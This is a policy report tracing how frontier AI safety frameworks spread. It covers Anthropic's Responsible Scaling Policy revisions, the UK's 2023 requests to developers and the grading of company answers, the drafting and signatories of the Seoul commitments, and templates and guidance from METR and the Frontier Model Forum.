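Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its pledge to pause if it could not make its models acceptably safe. Version 3 separates the safeguards that Anthropic will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to promote these recommendations but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

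Anthropic will keep at least its current protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends safeguards for the whole industry on models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make new and far deadlier weapons. Those safeguards would probably mean security close to RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic no longer promises to adopt them alone.

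Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the previous version, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals failed to match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will adopt the stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The previous version required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger publicly and lobby for regulation if it lowered its safeguards. Version 3 similarly requires Anthropic, if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, to report what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation.

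Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
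- Governments had moved slowly, and their attention had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements by itself. RAND described its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

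The new version replaces the pledge with two kinds of document. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it will publicly grade its progress. One goal is to test its own safeguards so thoroughly that its staff find more weaknesses than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic stresses that these goals are not hard commitments.

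Williams and Freund reacted badly to the update at first, largely because it dropped the pledge. They argue that this change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments and other companies. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. They add that Anthropic had let people believe its pledge was binding, despite the exception in the footnote, so some people now trust its other promises less.

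On balance, Williams and Freund came to accept the change. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because an admission could trigger very costly safeguards or a halt. Without that penalty, the company may find it easier to report risks candidly. But Anthropic still chooses its own goals and grades its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

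They also worry that other companies could cite Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks, particularly their promises to halt releases, without adding reports or roadmaps. But they welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match rivals' better safeguards, because it would help improvements spread too.

It is too early to tell which of these rivals will copy another. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in July 2026, kept the appendix of commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's current rewrite followed the Hugging Face breach, so it looks more like a response to the company's own failure than an imitation of Anthropic's retreat.

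## What governments asked of developers before Bletchley

The US and UK governments were asking developers for safety measures while Anthropic and OpenAI were still writing their first frameworks. The White House secured voluntary commitments in July 2023. In September the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked several leading companies to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

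### The White House commitments

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other leading developers promised the US government that they would test their models for dangers, share information about them and protect their weights from theft. They also promised to research AI risks, help people recognise AI-generated material and let outsiders report vulnerabilities. According to Microsoft (2023), it also joined Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI in promising to help develop recommended standards for handling large-scale risks, and to update the White House on progress at the end of the year. None of these promises required a company to define capability thresholds, or to publish a framework for what it would do when a model reached one.

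The UK government asked for many of the same things. Microsoft announced its response in a post called *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), and OpenAI also used its response to report what it had done since July. The most important addition was "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for what Anthropic calls responsible scaling.

### When the UK request went out

Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* reported that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in June 2023 to give UK officials access to their models for safety research. Formal talks with developers about the summit began on 4 September. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed five objectives, including identifying measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer.

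Donelan then discussed capability scaling in a speech at CogX, a technology festival in London. TechInformed reported that she invited developers to put forward their plans for it and said it should become as common as a smoke alarm in the kitchen. The festival most likely ran from 12 to 14 September, so she probably spoke about a week before Anthropic published its policy on 19 September.

The formal request was a letter, which the evidence dates only to September. Google DeepMind (2023) gives that month in its answer, and the UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, says the request came "last month". Donelan's statement to Parliament on 19 September, published as the UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), describes the talks with developers but doesn't mention a request for their policies. This weakly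 suggests that the letter had not yet gone out, though she may have left the request out. The public invitation probably came before Anthropic's policy, but the letter could have come before or after it.

Anthropic had spent about three months drafting its policy and must have started well before September, so its talks with the government affected, at most, when it published. The other companies had both Anthropic's policy and the government's letter before they answered, so their answers can't show which had more influence.

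The similar wording of "responsible capability scaling" and "Responsible Scaling Policy" probably comes from a shared source. Anthropic credited the idea to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals. Donelan's statement of 19 September lists Christiano among the outside advisers to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's team for evaluating risks from advanced AI. The government and Anthropic were therefore both hearing from him at about the same time.

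### The guidance paper

On 27 October the government published guidance to accompany the companies' answers, the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). It covers nine areas: the six from the White House commitments, capability scaling, the prevention of misuse, and controls on training data. For capability scaling, it describes seven practices:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing or deploying it, and keep monitoring them afterwards.
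2. Set risk thresholds in advance.
3. Commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, then reassess the risk that remains.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.
6. Share the details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Make people inside the company accountable, and let outsiders verify what it does.

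The paper recommends thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached them. The company should tell the government when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deploying it. It should also set lower buffer thresholds, so that it acts before a model becomes dangerous.

However, the government stressed that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". It described the paper as a potential menu and left each company to decide which practices applied to it. In *Figuring on Biggering*, a post from the week of the summit, Stilgoe objected that capability scaling could not be relied on for an honest assessment of AI risk.

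The paper resembled Anthropic's policy, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the two identical marks on all twelve criteria in its *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023). The criteria were broad yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposal exempted military systems, so two fairly different documents could have earned the same marks.

The companies could not have used the published paper to write their answers, because the paper and the answers came out at about the same time. Some may have seen drafts, since the government consulted companies while preparing the paper. Any that hadn't seen drafts had only the questions in Donelan's letter, and it is unclear how many questions there were. Google DeepMind wrote that the letter asked about seven areas, not nine, though the company's answer covers all nine.

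### What the companies said about capability scaling

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had answered by 27 October, and the UK government's press release that day named only these six. The government's page of answers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), has the same main title as the guidance. It is still dated 27 October but now includes a seventh company, Inflection. Inflection had joined the list by 31 October, when a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called it a late addition.

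The table sets each company's position on capability scaling beside the date of its first framework.

| Company | Position in October 2023 | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had published a policy with thresholds | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Promised a policy | 18 December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Described a possible system of risk categories and safeguards | 17 May 2024 |
| Microsoft | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy and a joint review board | February 2025 |
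| Amazon | No threshold policy reported by reviewers | February 2025 |
| Meta | No threshold policy reported by reviewers | February 2025 |
| Inflection | Answered too late for the reviews | None by December 2025 |

OpenAI originally promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". Its answer now uses the name "Preparedness Framework", so OpenAI must have edited the answer after choosing the new name. OpenAI named the risks it would track and promised a range of protective actions, but did not yet say what level of risk would trigger them.

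Google DeepMind described in more detail how a framework might work, but called it one approach it was exploring and made no firm promise. The company would assign each model to a risk category before training, based on how well it expected the model to perform, with some margin for error. It would then check during training that the model did not significantly exceed that forecast. The category would determine the safeguards, and a team that wanted to relax them would have to apply to an expert committee.

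This answer shows that Google DeepMind was working on a framework before OpenAI had published its own, and more than six months before the Seoul summit. So it can't have got the idea from OpenAI's finished document or the Seoul commitments, although they may have affected when it published. Anthropic's policy and the UK's letter both came early enough to have influenced the company.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also listed nearly the same risks, in answers dated one day apart. Both prioritized cyberattacks, biological threats, persuasion and a model's ability to replicate by itself. The UK guidance, published at the same time, recommends testing for all four. All three documents use the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation". None could have drawn on the others' published text, so the overlap must have come from earlier discussions or shared advisers.

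**Microsoft** relied largely on its partner, OpenAI. Microsoft (2023) told readers to consult OpenAI's answer alongside its own and referred them to OpenAI's unfinished policy. It also pointed to the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose review process dated from 2021, before any government asked for it. The board's capability thresholds triggered only a review, not specific safeguards. Microsoft also supported government licensing for developing highly capable models.

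Amazon and Meta offered less. According to the reviewers, Amazon's answer was short and was strongest on the physical security of its data centres. Meta's answer conflicted with parts of the request because Meta released its model weights openly. Several of the government's recommended practices, such as protecting weights from theft and withdrawing a misused model, are difficult or impossible once anyone can download the weights.

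The government said in its press release that several companies were "already putting into action" responsible capability scaling. This was a generous description, because only Anthropic had published a policy.

### How outsiders graded the answers

The most systematic review came from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the first six answers with the 42 practices they counted in the UK guidance. Fifteen researchers gave each answer two points for every practice it met, one for every practice it might have met and none for the rest, and at least two people checked each score. They converted each answer's total, out of a possible 84, into a percentage and a letter grade.

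| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | C |
| OpenAI | 74% | C |
| Amazon | 58% | E |
| Meta | 48% | F |

The scores don't reliably show which companies had a framework. Capability scaling accounts for only seven of the 42 practices, so a company could have scored 83% without meeting any of those seven. That is how Microsoft, which mostly referred readers to OpenAI's policy, finished about one point ahead of OpenAI. All three companies with a C lost most of their points on capability scaling. An answer that only might have met a practice still earned half the points, so Anthropic's 82% score doesn't mean it met 82% of the practices.

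The researchers called their work a rapid review and invited criticism. They hoped that comparing companies would encourage a "race to the top", a phrase Amodei used at Bletchley a few days later. So the government's request gave outsiders a way to put reputational pressure on developers, which is one way emulation is supposed to work.

MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) was much harsher. Its main author, Nate Soares, wants an indefinite pause in progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would have given every company an F. He thought the request for policies was a fine step, but much less important than independent risk assessments or limits on computing power. Even so, he ranked the companies in much the same order as the Leverhulme reviewers, with Anthropic first, Amazon fifth and Meta last. His colleague Matthew Gray ranked OpenAI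 level with Anthropic.

Gray also found that the exercise gave reviewers little to evaluate unless a company challenged the request or gave an obviously bad answer. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who found security flaws and another up to $20,000, but he wasn't sure the difference mattered. He thought a meaningful evaluation would also have to consider the companies' track records and other statements.

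The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined a single company in more depth. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's policy, the first of its kind, with the UK guidance on capability scaling. It recommended four main changes:

- Anthropic should define its thresholds by the absolute level of risk, in a way that others can verify.
- It should set separate thresholds for different dangers, such as biological and cyber misuse.
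- It should say when it will alert governments to a risk. The policy mentioned this only for the case of a bad actor scaling up dangerously fast.
- It should let outsiders examine both its testing methods and its results.

For the first change, IAPS looked at how much risk other industries accept. For an accident that kills at least 1,000 people, which is also how Anthropic defined a catastrophe, the maximum risk they tolerate ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion per year. The risk they consider broadly acceptable is usually about a hundred times lower. IAPS thought Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than this. So even the policy that the other reviewers ranked first or joint first fell well short of the government's guidance.

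### What the request achieved

Within at most eight weeks of Donelan's request, six competing companies had published answers on the same broad topics. OpenAI had publicly promised a policy, and Google DeepMind had described one it was considering. Both companies then had more to lose by not following through, although they might have published their policies just as soon without the request.

The request was much less effective with companies that had little to report. Donelan did not ask them to adopt a framework by any particular date, and she sent her letter before the government published its guidance on what a good one would contain. Microsoft could answer by referring to another company's unfinished policy, and Amazon by describing general security practices. Neither they nor Meta published a framework in the following fifteen months.

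All three finally published in February 2025, after promising at Seoul to do so by the Paris summit. The same companies' very different responses to the two requests suggest that the second, which had agreed terms and a deadline, was more effective. But by then they also had several rivals' frameworks to learn from, and models had become more capable. The deadline probably explains why they published when they did, but we can't tell how much longer they would have waited without it.

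## How the Seoul commitments were drawn up and signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, set common terms for frameworks. But each company could still set its own limits and judge whether its models had reached them.

### What the companies promised

The text on the UK government's website groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

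| Outcome | Commitment | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | I | Assess risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close its models are to them |
| | III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold |
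| | V | Keep improving its ability to do all this |
| Be accountable | VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources |
| Be transparent | VII | Publish how it is carrying out the first six commitments |
| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any |

Most of the text depends on commitment II, under which a company must name the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It should take advice from "trusted actors", which can include the government of the country where it is headquartered.

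Suppose a company sets its threshold for intolerable risk at a model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. It tests its models for signs of that ability and describes the safeguards it would add. If a model reaches the threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that the safeguards bring the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

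*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this last promise a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But its strength depends on how honestly the company assesses the remaining risk and where it sets the threshold, and a company that sets the threshold very high may never have to stop.

A company can define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people will use the model, as long as someone could assess whether a model has crossed them. So Naver and Cohere did not break their promise merely by leaving capability thresholds out of their frameworks, although they still had to set some other kind of threshold.

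The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose models lag behind could argue that it has nothing to test, but the text does not exempt it from the promise to publish.

The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, which covers all six areas of the 2023 White House commitments. One is to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from theft. This wording still allowed companies such as Meta to publish their weights.

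### In what sense a framework was required

No company could sign the commitments without promising to publish a framework, and in that sense they "required" one, as Wilhelm (2025) writes in *AI Policy Corner*, an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But the text calls the commitments voluntary and contains no penalty for breaking them. It also appoints no one to check the frameworks and gives no one the power to remove a company from the list.

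The governments did not bind themselves to enforce the promise either. The UK government lists the text on its website as "Guidance". On the same day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a separate statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it they took note of the companies' commitments, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledged the commitments without adopting them.

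Publicity was therefore the main means of enforcement. However, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose release would do more harm than good. They should still share the details with trusted actors such as governments.

Computer Weekly also asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson called the agreement "a historic first" and gave no date. The question was reasonable because four leading developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. Publication was the better promise for governments without legal powers to ask for, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, while outsiders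 can't easily see whether it has given officials private access to a model.

Jamie Moles, a manager at the security company ExtraHop, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* that the agreement felt like "a classic case of empty promises" because its principles were so vague. This criticism applies more to the thresholds, which each company defines for itself, than to the promise to publish by a given date.

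The companies also knew when they signed that a law might follow. In the governments' press release, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. The British government later began drafting an AI bill. The technology ministry intended the bill to make the existing voluntary commitments legally binding, according to media reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

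### Who recruited the sixteen

The public statements disagree slightly about who created the commitments. In the UK government's press release, the two governments wrote that they had "secured commitment" from the companies, which suggests that officials asked for it. Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said that companies had established the commitments "in collaboration with" the two governments. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, thanked the governments for "developing a framework", and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, praised their leadership in establishing the commitments.

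Compliments in a press release are weak evidence of who did the work. They are consistent with officials drafting the text and companies then negotiating it, but nobody involved seems to have published an account in English of who first approached each company or who wrote the drafts.

The two governments shared the formal roles. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired the leaders' session on the first day, and Michelle Donelan and Lee co-chaired the ministers' session on the second. The British government probably did more of the work with companies, at least outside Korea. Donelan's ministry had already asked developers for their safety policies in 2023, and the UK government later kept the official list of signatories.

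All seven companies that answered the 2023 request signed at Seoul. According to Infosecurity Magazine, eight of the sixteen signatories had agreed at Bletchley to give deeper access to future models. British officials therefore already had agreements or correspondence with about half of the signatories and only had to bring in the rest.

**Naver and Samsung** are both Korean, and the simplest explanation for their signing is that their own government invited them. Neither has a statement in the press release. The Korean government also offered companies a less demanding way to support the summit. On 22 May, Samsung, SK Telecom, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others backed a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). Samsung also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but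 SK Telecom never did, so a large Korean company could take part in the summit without promising a framework.

In their statements, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates, presented signing as entry into a group of leading companies. G42's technology chief was "proud to join this coalition of companies", and the institute's chief executive was delighted to join "the other global AI players here in Seoul". If that was part of the appeal, the governments recruited signatories partly through the same rivalry for status that leads companies to copy each other. The Emirati government also signed the ministers' statement the next day.

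Zhipu had less backing from its government. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions in person, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the signatories of the ministers' statement. China also declined to sign the leaders' declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said the promise of human-level AI brought a responsibility to make it safe. He did not say who had invited the company. Two Chinese academics and the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, also welcomed the commitments in the press release, so the organisers had several Chinese contacts who might have helped.

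Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the commitments would promote "broader implementation" of practices like the company's Preparedness Framework. That meant its rivals would have to do work that OpenAI had already done.

Others supported the text but emphasised different things. Nick Clegg of Meta mostly described the company's new open model and safety tools, and hoped for "continued streamlining" of international initiatives. Gomez of Cohere listed disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, and wanted companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems. Cohere's framework, published nine months later, similarly focuses on existing harms. This suggests the company was following priorities it already had when it signed, rather than simply writing a poor version of Anthropic's policy.

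### The four later signatories

NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined with much less publicity. The British government recorded their addition on 7 February 2025 in one line. MLex asked the technology ministry to comment but got no response, so it is unclear whether the four asked to join or officials approached them.

They had little in common. Besides Magic, they included NVIDIA, which mainly designs chips; MiniMax, which made chatbots of fictional characters; and 01.AI, which specialised in open-source language models.

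The additions raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. In January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had noted that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. It hoped that more would announce their support in Paris, which it saw as possible groundwork for an international consensus within the industry. The timing fits an effort to add names before the summit, since a company that wanted time to write a framework would hardly have joined three days before the deadline.

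### Where the wording came from

If governments were passing on Anthropic's design, traces of its policy should appear first in the UK's guidance of October 2023 and then in the Seoul text. Three phrases allow a rough test of this.

| Idea | Anthropic, September 2023 | UK guidance, October 2023 | Seoul text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit set in advance | "capability thresholds" | "risk thresholds" | "thresholds" for intolerable risk |
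| A halt | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | "pause development and/or deployment" | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
| A safety margin | A "buffer" against "overshooting" | "buffer thresholds" against "overshooting" | Monitoring "how close" a model is to a breach |

The third phrase, "overshooting" a threshold, is the best evidence for the first step. Many people who write about risk use the words "threshold" and "pause", but Anthropic and the UK government, in documents published 38 days apart, both described the danger of overshooting and proposed a buffer to prevent it.

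British officials also had Anthropic's own account to draw on. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* repeats answers that the company had sent in a letter dated 5 October, 22 days before the guidance came out. The answers cover nine areas the government had outlined, starting with responsible capability scaling. The government wrote that its guidance included practices that "some frontier AI organisations are already implementing". At the time, Anthropic was the only company with a published policy of this kind.

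However, Anthropic and the British government were both also hearing from Paul Christiano, so the phrases could have reached them from him.

The second step, from the British guidance to the Seoul commitments, is easier to establish. In 2023 the UK defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". The Seoul definition is the same except that it adds "or systems" and drops "today's". Both documents also use "mitigations" for safeguards and "residual" for the risk that remains after them. Whoever drafted the Seoul text almost certainly worked from the British paper or from another document that copied it.

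The Seoul commitments left out much of the detail in the British guidance. The guidance recommended thresholds that different observers would apply in the same way, whereas the Seoul text says only that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed them. The advice to tell the government each time a model reached a threshold became a general promise to share details with trusted actors as appropriate. The commitments also omitted the suggestion that a company's board should approve its policy. The text may have needed to be less specific because it had to suit sixteen very different companies.

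The Seoul commitments made one part of the British guidance stricter. The guidance had recommended only that companies prepare for a pause, but the companies at Seoul promised to halt if no safeguards were enough.

The comparison supports *From Turing to Tomorrow*, which describes the frameworks promised at Seoul as inspired by those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), describes the Seoul promise as one to publish policies on "responsible capability scaling", a term the UK used in 2023 that does not appear in the Seoul text. A company that wrote its framework from the Seoul text alone would still have adopted part of Anthropic's basic design.

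### What happened to the demand after Seoul

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including France, and representatives of the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds with companies, academics and civil society. They named two abilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The ministers called having proposals ready for the summit in France an "ambition", a weaker commitment than the deadline the companies had accepted.

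Each company had agreed to set its own risk thresholds, and could not use slow progress between governments as a reason to wait. Some coverage confused the two promises. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the thresholds were "to be decided in France".

The French organisers gave their summit a much wider agenda, with five workstreams: AI for the public good, the labour market, culture, trust and safety, and global governance. Wilhelm wrote afterwards that the rhetoric in Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which disappointed some civil society groups and raised doubts about the future of the Seoul commitments. Even so, six companies published frameworks within two weeks of the summit. The agreed date still seems to have influenced companies, although safety was no longer the main theme.

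Companies gained another place to report on their safety work. On 7 February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a tool for reporting on the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers. According to MLex, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it. But the tool covered a different code, so it did not measure whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments.

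The British government continued to raise the subject, though gently. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked what it was doing to ensure that signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She mentioned no consequences for companies that had missed the deadline five months earlier.

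The commitments did not expire at the Paris summit, since signatories must keep reviewing their practices and publicly explain any change of approach. But the Seoul text sets no deadline after Paris, so a company that had published nothing by then had no later date to meet. The text also did not require the hosts of the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, to follow up.

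## Evaluators and industry bodies that helped companies write frameworks

Thirteen of the companies that signed at Seoul had less than nine months to write a kind of document they had never published before, but they could draw on outside help. METR offered a public outline and sample text, the Frontier Model Forum set out what its members could agree on, and the British government held a conference where companies could show their drafts. This help could explain some of the similarity between frameworks.

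### METR's proposal

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR writes that it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic's own announcement is good evidence for this, since a company has little reason to give away credit for its own idea. Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for help with its commitments, particularly with tests of whether a model can act autonomously, and wrote that the group's framework "inspired our approach". So Anthropic, the company others are supposed to have copied, was itself working from an outside design.

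METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. METR proposed that every policy answer five questions:

- What would tests have to find for further scaling to be unsafe?
- Which of the company's current protections are necessary to contain catastrophic risks?
- How will the company catch early warning signs?
- Will it pause if it can't improve its protections quickly enough?
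- How can outsiders check that it keeps its word, and what prevents rushed or secret changes to the policy?

METR used biological weapons as an example. If tests showed that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory work, the developer would need to make sure that users could not get this help and that thieves could not steal the weights. If it could not block such help, it could not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as possible and stop developing such models until its security improved.

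METR also wrote sample language for each part and guidance on much simpler policies for developers behind the frontier. It wanted the format to appeal both to people who favoured a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since both could agree to stop if tests found a dangerous capability and to continue if they did not. This probably helped frameworks spread, because a company could adopt one without conceding that its models were dangerous.

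METR had been consulting "several parties" about responsible scaling. A footnote to that phrase cites public statements by Anthropic, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and a California state senator. All three were therefore discussing the idea by the time METR published its proposal, and METR had probably spoken to them.

### Examples and templates

Three months after the Seoul summit, METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It quoted the first four Seoul commitments, followed by clauses from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies under eight headings. Someone drafting a threshold for biological weapons could see how all three companies had worded theirs. METR updated the document in November 2024, when most signatories had not yet published a framework.

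The leaders' texts were less useful to a company whose models lagged well behind, since it might never need most of the safeguards in them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in template for such companies, with two stages:

1. The company runs cheap tests. It may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model scores below set limits on general ability and on dangerous skills, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data.
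2. If a model fails any of these conditions, stricter rules take effect. The company must run more thorough tests, strengthen its safeguards and halt development if the safeguards are not ready.

METR left the limits in its template blank but supplied test scores for comparison. On one test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%. The template also has spaces for the company to explain how it chose its thresholds and to give examples of intolerable risk, both of which the Seoul commitments require. A company that filled in every blank would have covered much of what it had promised in those commitments.

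The template may have come too late for many of them. It is undated but links to a paper from December 2024, so METR finished this version no more than about ten weeks before the Paris summit, and possibly after it.

METR later wrote a second example framework for companies facing European rules. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and was last updated in August 2025, after all twelve companies had published their frameworks. METR put it in the public domain so that anyone could reuse the text, and offered an earlier version in English, French and Chinese. METR describes its drafts as "illustrative only" and invites developers to contact it for help.

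### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* dates its guidance to 8 November 2024, when three of these six members had no framework.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* divides a framework into five components: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, reducing risks, and governance. Footnotes link each component to the Seoul commitments it would help fulfil. The Forum described the result as a "preliminary consensus among member firms", based on the commitments, members' published frameworks and expert advice. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could therefore see what their competitors considered an acceptable framework before they published their own.

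The guidance repeats some of the leading companies' choices. It suggests that a company might reassess risks at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had chosen those multiples for their own tests, but had applied them to effective compute rather than capabilities.

In other respects the Forum asked for less than its members had already done. It named weapons and cyberattacks as risks that every framework should cover, but found no broad consensus on other risks such as autonomy, which all three leaders had included. The Seoul commitments promise a halt if no safeguards are enough, but the Forum calls more vaguely for "appropriate action", such as restricting further development and public deployment. Some members went beyond the Forum's minimum. Meta's framework covers only the two agreed areas of risk, but Microsoft's and Amazon's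 also cover automated AI research.

The Frontier Model Forum published a second brief, on thresholds, on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. It introduced its series of technical reports later, when by its count twelve frameworks had already been published. The reports can't have shaped the first versions of those frameworks, but they could influence revisions, and Google now cites them.

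### The San Francisco conference

On 19 September 2024, the British government announced in *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* that it would hold a conference in the San Francisco area on 21 and 22 November, less than three months before the deadline. Companies were to share ideas there as they refined their frameworks. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, organised the conference with GovAI.

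In the call for submissions, reproduced in the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the organisers invited signatories to present all or part of a draft framework and get feedback. They also asked what made it difficult for companies without a framework to write one, and what resources would help. They planned for about 100 people and closed the event to the public.

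The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request says that the event was "primarily held for signatories" and that officials wanted people with practical experience, such as staff who had developed a framework. It lists more than forty other organisations whose researchers were invited, including METR and the Frontier Model Forum.

Six signatories published their first frameworks within three months of the conference. They already had a February deadline, so the timing doesn't show that the conference made them publish. The plans also don't show which companies brought drafts or changed them afterwards. But at the conference a government offered rivals a private room to learn from each other, so brokering and emulation are hard to separate in this period.

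The AI Security Institute's written advice came out in March 2025, after the deadline, when only NVIDIA might still have been able to use it for the first version of its framework. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought a good framework should contain, and grouped the practices under risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

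### G42's advisers

G42 is the clearest case of a signatory that used outside help. It says it built its framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In its press release, G42 credited both with helping to shape its governance and its strategies for reducing risk.

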